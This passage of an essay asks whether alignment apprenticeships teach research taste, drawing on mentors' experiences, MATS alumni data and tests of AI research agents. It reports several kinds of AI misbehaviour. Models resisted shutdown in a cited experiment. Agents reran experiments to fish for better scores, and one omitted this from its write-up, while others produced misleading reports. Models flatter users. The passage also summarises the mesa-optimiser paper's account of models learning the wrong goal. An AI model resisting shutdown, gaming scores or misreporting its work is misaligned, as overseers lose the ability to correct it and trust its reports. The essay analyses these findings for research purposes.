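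Preregistration is easiest for tactical questions, but it can help with problem choice too. Before starting on a new interpretability method, a student could write down which simple alternative the method has to beat, on which practical task, and by how much, to justify another year on the problem. They could then show the test to their mentor and to someone who thinks the whole approach is a mistake. If both agree beforehand that the test is fair, neither can easily reinterpret the result to suit their own view.

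## What has happened to apprentices in alignment

In 2021 John Wentworth took on an apprentice as an explicit experiment, but he chose not to define success in advance. He wrote in *The Apprentice Experiment* that if the project went as well as he hoped, the result would be obvious, so he saw no need for proxies. Even so, he is one of the few mentors in alignment to have said publicly what he planned to teach, how he taught it and what he got wrong.

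### Wentworth's apprentice

The apprentice, Aysajan, taught at a Canadian business school and had a PhD in operations research. He had asked on LessWrong whether he could be someone's apprentice. Wentworth had planned to advertise, screen people for basic technical skills and a compatible personality, and then choose at random, because success with a hand-picked star would show little about the training. Aysajan posted before Wentworth had advertised. Wentworth thought Aysajan's CV was fairly typical, though he admitted that few people would have the nerve to write such a post.

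Aysajan was to spend a few months on the kinds of projects Wentworth had done before alignment. He would read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description in the MIT or Caltech catalogue, then choose ten or twenty hard problems to guide his work. To find candidates, the two also discussed which science-fiction technologies or magic powers he would like to have, so he was practising strategic taste from the first weeks. Meanwhile, they worked on smaller problems, such as how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, a topic Aysajan was already researching.

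When a reader later asked how it had gone, Wentworth replied that he and Aysajan never really got a practice loop going on the hard problems. He thought one mistake was giving Aysajan so much freedom to choose what to work on, and that he should have assigned problems, especially early on. They had spent a lot of time at the start on problem choice, including Richard Hamming's questions to fellow scientists about what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them, but Wentworth now thought this belonged later. He had also realised only late that Aysajan lacked the habit of thinking up concrete examples, which he came to see as necessary for getting much out of technical study.

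Wentworth is a critic of mainstream alignment agendas, so he would presumably have liked to report that newcomers can choose problems from the beginning. That makes his verdict harder to dismiss than the same verdict from a professor who needs students for his own projects.

But the practice was mostly outside alignment, so the problems Wentworth wished he had assigned would have been closer to exercises than to parts of his own research. His verdict supports delaying problem choice, though he didn't say for how long. It doesn't support spending years on a mentor's agenda.

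One apprentice's case also can't show whether freedom was the problem. After mentoring at MATS in 2022, Wentworth concluded that full-time attention and small teams matter a lot. He found that about three people working on the same problems in the same room stayed far more focused than people in other arrangements, with the same amount of his time. Aysajan worked alone, and that or his missing skill with examples could have stalled him even if Wentworth had assigned every problem. The MATS participants don't provide a clean comparison, because by then Wentworth had changed several things at once. As *MATS Models* describes, he gave each team member a specialised role (theorist, experimentalist, or someone to draw out and write up the ideas) and revised his exercises.

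Another commenter on Wentworth's plan had made one full attempt at training an apprentice, in a completely different field and with stricter selection. That apprentice became world-class and now runs a successful start-up. Someone who had heard only that story would have a very different view of apprenticeship.

### Nanda and full reverse-engineering

Neel Nanda started on a senior researcher's agenda and later publicly gave up its most ambitious goal. After Cambridge and several research internships, he joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah on circuits, the parts of a neural network that perform identifiable functions. One example they studied is the induction head, which detects text that has appeared before and predicts that whatever followed it last time will follow again.

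By early 2023 Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, he compared his work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. He wanted to know what algorithms a network was running, and thought the core of the field was whether people could take one finished network and understand it, even if it took a lot of time and effort. One of his projects concerned grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. He concentrated on understanding the finished network, and found that the explanation of what had happened during training "just fell out". This might count as a move away from Olah's work on language models if measured by topic divergence, but he had kept the agenda's standard of success.

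In July 2025, Nanda, who by then ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin that this ambition was probably dead. He had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expected anyone to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive, though he didn't think any other approach would provide a guarantee either. He also thought sparse autoencoders were overrated, and making them for a single family of models had taken his team 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3.

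I would call this revising the framing from within. Nanda still thinks researchers should look inside models, and that understanding 90% of what happens there would help with testing and monitoring them. He gave up the goal of complete understanding and the preference for sophisticated tools. When other researchers reported that some models resisted being shut down, his colleague Sen Rajamanoharan started by reading the models' written reasoning, which seemed to express concern about not finishing their maths problems. The resistance disappeared when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown mattered more. The team ended the project there, though someone who still held the standard Nanda described in 2023 might have thought it had barely begun.

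Nanda's case counts against the strongest version of Kulveit's worry, that a few years inside an agenda leave people unable to see what is wrong with it. He can explain in detail why full reverse-engineering looks out of reach, partly because he spent years pursuing it. But he also led a team with the resources to test the agenda's main tool on a huge scale, which an ordinary apprentice could not do. And at least two years passed between his leaving Anthropic and the interview with Wiblin. If he had trained elsewhere, he might have given up on that goal sooner, or never learned enough to see the problem.

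He also told Wiblin that interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, partly because it has better tutorials, some of which he wrote, and needs less computing power to get started. So newcomers without mentors can still pick up a framing from whatever teaching material is good and free.

Nanda now supervises fellows at MATS, and he advises beginners to put off the hardest part of research by starting with a well-defined project, such as extending an existing paper. Paul Bogdan, a former fellow, has worked with him on interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer. The topic may be excellent, but Nanda considers it neglected and encourages newcomers to pursue it, so Bogdan's work on it doesn't show that he chose a problem his mentor wouldn't have chosen.

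The fellows who trained with Nanda before he changed his mind would be more informative. If they learned judgement from him, some should have come to doubt full reverse-engineering on their own, perhaps before he did. If they mainly absorbed his framing, they should either still be pursuing full reverse-engineering or have stopped when he did. MATS reports alumni outcomes by cohort, not by mentor, so its figures don't show which happened.

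### The origins of the mesa-optimisation paper

Kulveit and Shah drew opposite lessons from the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, and the way its authors worked gives each of them some support.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an example of how a trained network could end up with the wrong goal. If developers reward an AI system for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red, the system might learn to look for doors or for red things. Both goals produce the same behavior until someone puts the system in a maze with a blue door and some red objects.

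Evan Hubinger described how the paper came about in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. As an undergraduate, he met people from MIRI at a conference, and they invited him to do a programming internship. While there, he attended MIRI's summer fellows programme, where people were discussing "optimization daemons", the existing name for this problem. He and some other participants decided to investigate it, which led to the paper. Paul Christiano supervised his research at OpenAI only afterwards. Hubinger gave the same order of events on another podcast, The Inside View.

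The programme left participants some room for their own ideas. They had all of 10 July 2018 to write up something they had been thinking about, and they produced 28 posts (Pace, 2019, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*). Joar Skalse, who became one of the paper's authors, wrote about how two agents with the same source code could pursue different goals. That August, Hubinger attended a weekend workshop where interns from MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI discussed open problems, according to CHAI (2018).

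Shah seems to be right that the authors had plenty of contact with senior people. The problem was already under discussion around MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, is the fifth author, listed separately from the four who contributed equally. The authors also thanked 14 people by name for feedback on earlier versions, including Christiano and Shah, so Shah presumably knew something first-hand about how the authors worked.

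Kulveit also has a point, because the authors reframed the problem. They thought the idea of daemons was potentially misleading and hoped to replace it. The term had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, and it made a daemon sound like a person. In their account, a mesa-optimiser is just a network that runs a search, with no separate agent inside it. They also distinguished outer alignment, whether the training objective matches what the programmers want, from inner alignment, whether the network pursues that objective.

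Hubinger and his coauthors took their problem from senior researchers and supplied much of the framing themselves. They did more than extend an agenda, but this isn't a clear case of independent judgement, because people at MIRI already thought the problem mattered. It does suggest that newcomers can improve how a field poses a question before they have shown they can find important questions of their own.

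Hubinger's later views are just as hard to classify. By 2020 he was working at MIRI but described his approach as quite different from that of many colleagues. He agreed with them that inner alignment was the biggest obstacle to making scaled-up versions of current AI systems safe but, unlike them, thought it might be solvable without finding another way to build AI. He said Christiano had influenced him. He would look independent to someone who compared him only with MIRI, but he might also look like a follower of Christiano. His mix of influences resembles the combination of two dissimilar mentors that Liénard and colleagues found helpful in the life sciences.

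Kulveit and Shah argued about this paper because it had succeeded. To learn whether the arrangement works, someone would have to follow everyone who attended that summer, including those whose ideas produced no results.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS has tracked far more apprentices than anyone else in alignment. MATS (2026) used five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations, publication records and an alumni survey to help design its selection process for autumn 2026. The published results include a good deal about whether former fellows stay in the field and publish, but nothing about who chose the problems they now work on or how close those problems are to their mentors'.

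MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied with details of their employers, funding and papers. In the results by cohort, the share working at AI safety organisations is at least 83% in every cohort, but the accompanying summary gives 50–80% or more, so I wouldn't rely on either figure. MATS also acknowledges that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. About four in five respondents from the older cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with just over half of those from the more recent cohorts, who had had less time.

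MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS concluded that connections and validation mattered most. Skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, though the CV, connections and references together received 75. As with laureates' students, it is hard to tell whether success came from what people learned or from whom they knew. Even those who named skill could have meant that they learned to run experiments, without getting better at choosing problems.

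An earlier survey is more revealing because it includes alumni's own comments. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. One said the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Nanda would probably be pleased by this comment, and Kulveit would probably be alarmed. Which reaction is right depends on whether the person can now say where those world-models are wrong, and we can't tell that from the comment.

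In the same survey, 82% said their peers provided a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. This fits Shah's suggestion that PhD students learn a lot from each other. If this holds more generally, living and working alongside people from other streams may give fellows some protection from a single mentor's framing.

About 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, which gave them more freedom to choose problems than most jobs do. But independent researchers can still continue a mentor's agenda. One alumnus had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. Another was trying to turn an idea developed at MATS into a PhD project. A third had about ten ideas of their own and planned to start with the quick ones that connected with other people's work.

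The best sign of independence is that some alumni have started organisations. According to MATS, 10% of those who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. One respondent to the 2024 survey had helped found Timaeus to pursue a particular research agenda, and thought a similar one would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and is now a MATS mentor, says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the programme.

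Founders do have to decide what is worth working on, both for themselves and for other people. However, someone could build an organisation around a mentor's idea, and founding one also takes ambition and a talent for raising money. The figure doesn't show whether the other 90%, most of whom work for somebody else, choose their own problems. If 80 out of 100 alumni have jobs in AI safety, MATS would report 80% whether all of them were working on problems their managers chose or half had persuaded their managers to take up something new.

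MATS came closer to testing problem choice in winter 2023–24, when alumni graded fellows' research plans. MATS reports a median score of 76 out of 100. But the graders had been through the same programme, so a high score may partly reflect tastes the fellow and grader both picked up there. By the end, fellows also felt much less held back by a lack of experience with a specific alignment agenda. We'd expect that from anyone who had spent months working on an agenda, whether or not they could now judge it.

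Mentors' evaluations are even less suited to detecting independence. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A fellow who carries out the mentor's idea very well could get top marks on all four, while one who correctly concludes in week three that the idea is a dead end, and says so, might score lower on execution.

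Waiting longer would help, but the wait will probably be longer than MATS hopes. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS said a fellow's impact was difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months later. Students of future prizewinners took about ten years to pull ahead, and even the first MATS fellows finished less than five years ago. A MATS organiser also thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of that programme's impact. If so, we could survey nearly everyone and still learn little about those few fellows, especially if one or two of them didn't reply.

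MATS already has some of the data needed to measure how far fellows move from their mentors' topics. Applicants for the cohort that finished on 4 December 2026 chose among tracks, and MATS described each track's research agenda and mentors. MATS also counts the later papers and citations of each fellow in its recent cohorts, which its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls a narrow outcome. Someone could compare the subjects of those papers with the mentor's, as Xing and colleagues did for chemists and physicists, but would still have to ask the fellows whose idea each paper was and what they had turned down to write it.

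## Does apprenticeship still teach taste when AI agents run the experiments?

Newcomers have usually worked in exchange for a mentor's guidance. They write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, so the mentor gets more done than one person could. Nearly everyone in the career studies trained this way. AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours or days at a time, can now do much of the newcomers' work.

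Coding has changed most. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. How well agents handle the rest of an apprentice's job depends a lot on how clearly someone has defined the task.

### Tasks with a clear score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret results, separately from how well they code. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single powerful AI chip and reports the results. The first model then proposes another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

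The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and gave their instructions to the same coding model, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed.

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

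This measures tactical taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and each task came with a fast and accurate measure of progress. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that some of the models' skill depends on having a score to improve.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the tasks probably explain this more than the models do.

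### Open-ended research

Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Their results were compared with those of a recent human method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its own in its write-up.

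Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still couldn't fully match it. So these agents had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

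The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly added caveats to their papers when they should probably have started again.

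Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that members of its team are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. The model was Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of only 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, so a newer model might do better. But a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers failed in much the same way.

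These agents failed mostly at tactical taste. They had reasonable ideas, but they couldn't tell when a negative result was too weak to justify giving up. They didn't have to choose the problem themselves. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a paper and decide what to test next, which is closer to strategic taste, though the paper still gives them a topic.

### What mentors still need from apprentices

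METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that agents outperform people on tasks with small budgets and fall behind on tasks with large ones. A mentor may therefore prefer an agent for a quick answer to a small question, but a project that takes several months still needs a person.

This removes some of the work that used to make newcomers useful. An agent could probably finish Shevlane's day of cataloguing reactions to GPT-2 in minutes. A mentor who has held back a good idea because a newcomer might execute it badly can now give it to an agent and get some sort of result within a week.

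Agents may be taking over decisions as well as labour. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claims that Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions. If agents also make most tactical decisions elsewhere, apprentices will have fewer to practise on.

Mentors have other reasons to take apprentices, though. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that his life is much easier if the people on his team are great researchers, and a mentor who gives the work to an agent doesn't gain such a colleague. Fellowships also exist partly to bring people into the field, whether or not the mentor needs help.

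Apprentices can also check what agents produce. Owen and Bye's team had to verify every result because the write-ups were misleading. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A newcomer who spends a summer checking an agent's claims would get a lot of practice at reading results but very little at choosing problems, unless the mentor uses the time saved on debugging to discuss what to work on next.

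### More feedback, less handling

Faster experiments weaken the argument that newcomers should defer to their mentors because they get so little feedback of their own. In the earlier model of bias and noise, a newcomer whose mentor had a bias of half a point needed 14 projects to do better than the mentor's ratings. That takes almost five years at three projects a year, but 14 months at twelve a year.

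However, the projects have to produce reliable results. If agents rerun experiments until the scores look good, projects will seem more promising than they were, and doing more of them won't remove that error. Agents may also cut a month-long experiment to a day, but they can't do much to shorten the years it can take to learn whether anyone needed the answer. Mentors have agents too, so they can test more of their own ideas and correct some of their mistakes.

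Newcomers who delegate everything may also miss the hands-on experience that Shah thought they needed to tell which plans would fail. Someone who has watched the same training run give three different scores will probably be suspicious of a small improvement, while a newcomer who has only read an agent's tidy report may not know to question it. The TasteVal experts chose good experiments without writing any code, which shows that people can use tactical taste this way. But they already had research experience in the areas they worked on, so their results can't show that a beginner could learn it this way.

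A newcomer could reduce this problem by doing the first experiment of each kind by hand, including a few repeats, and leaving later ones to an agent. Predicting each result before the agent starts would also help. In one version of their test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments. The model often wrote numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, though this difference could be due to chance.

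### Models as advisers

A newcomer can also ask a model for the advice a mentor would otherwise give. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thought models were quite bad at expert-level work but pretty good at junior-level work, and that this was enough to make a new field much easier to enter.

He thought people used models too passively. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper can't easily tell whether they have understood it. He suggested that readers ask the model for exercises and questions, or summarise the whole paper to it in their own words and get feedback on what they missed. This is close to his advice about repeating a mentor's argument back to them, except that a student can do it with a model at any hour and as often as they like.

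Models also tend to flatter. Nanda suggests making criticism the response that would please the user, for example by telling the model that a friend wrote the text and will be sad if the feedback holds anything back. This probably produces more criticism, but the model may criticise good ideas as harshly as bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar problem with their AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but since both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether it was recognising bad work or would have rejected any paper. A student could avoid this problem by giving the model ten ideas and asking it to rank them, as Shevlane suggested doing with a senior researcher.

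Even an honest and competent model could give thousands of newcomers the same framing. If all the fellows at MATS take their main advice from one model, they may all neglect the same problem, whereas mentors who are each wrong about something different would at least lead them to make different mistakes.

Nanda suggests putting an important question to all the best models and having one of them combine the answers. That should remove some random errors, but it won't help with blind spots that the models share. A 2026 experiment suggests how large these blind spots can be. Seven models from two companies read only the main findings of alignment papers, and each model proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Together, they proposed all eight of the experiments withheld from one paper, but only two of the seven withheld from another.

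All five that the models missed involved inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers train a model on bad behaviour while explicitly asking for it, so that the model is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. The researchers had connected their finding to this technique, but none of the models proposed the connection. Some of the models' other proposals were sensible, so this doesn't prove that they have bad taste. But a newcomer who asked all seven models what to do next would have got seven long lists without that idea.

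Training models to agree with experts could make them better advisers but also more conventional ones. Anthropic has built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 comparisons between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Because the benchmark deliberately concentrates on cases where researchers agree, a model could score very well by learning what the field already likes, and would lose marks for recognising a good proposal that most researchers underrate. Newcomers who relied on such a model would be deferring to the field's consensus, which may be safer than deferring to one mentor but is no closer to independent judgement.

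### Three years on a short forecast

Some projections leave little time for an apprenticeship of three years or more. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. But if the 2028 date were right, someone who started a three-year apprenticeship now would finish about a year after superintelligence arrived.

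Shah expects slower progress. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that the first automated AI researchers would probably be expensive and inefficient, so getting from them to explosive progress would take years rather than months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so newcomers may not get a clear warning either way.

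Uncertainty about dates doesn't automatically favour a short apprenticeship. Suppose an apprentice does one unit of useful work a year. After one year of training they could do two units a year independently, and after three years of training they could do three. If human researchers remain useful for T years, and T is at least three, the totals are

one year of training: 1 + 2(T − 1) = 2T − 1

three years of training: 3 + 3(T − 3) = 3T − 6.

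The shorter training is better if T is less than five years. But someone who thinks T is equally likely to be three or fifteen should expect 17 units from the shorter training and 21 from the longer, because the longer training produces much more when T is fifteen. The shorter training would be better only if work in the three-year case were more than five times as valuable as work in the fifteen-year case. That is possible, since the last work before very capable AI could matter a lot. These numbers are invented, and the answer would also change if agents made the third year of training unnecessary.

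Newcomers don't have to decide in advance how long to train. Nanda told Wiblin that people should treat a PhD as a place to learn, and should leave when something better comes along. He persuaded one student, Josh Engels, to leave a few years early and join Nanda's team. But he thought the field still needed people who could set new research agendas. He said PhDs are often better than company jobs for learning this, because students can do whatever they want and may have to work things out alone for a while.

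If tactical taste is what agents are learning fastest, a newcomer who spends three years learning only that may finish with a skill that is no longer scarce. Short timelines are therefore a reason to start practising problem choice earlier than Shah's advice implies, even if most early choices are bad. In a twelve-week fellowship, for example, a fellow could work mainly on the mentor's problem, use agents to take two or three of their own ideas as far as a first result, and then ask the mentor which one is worth another month of work.
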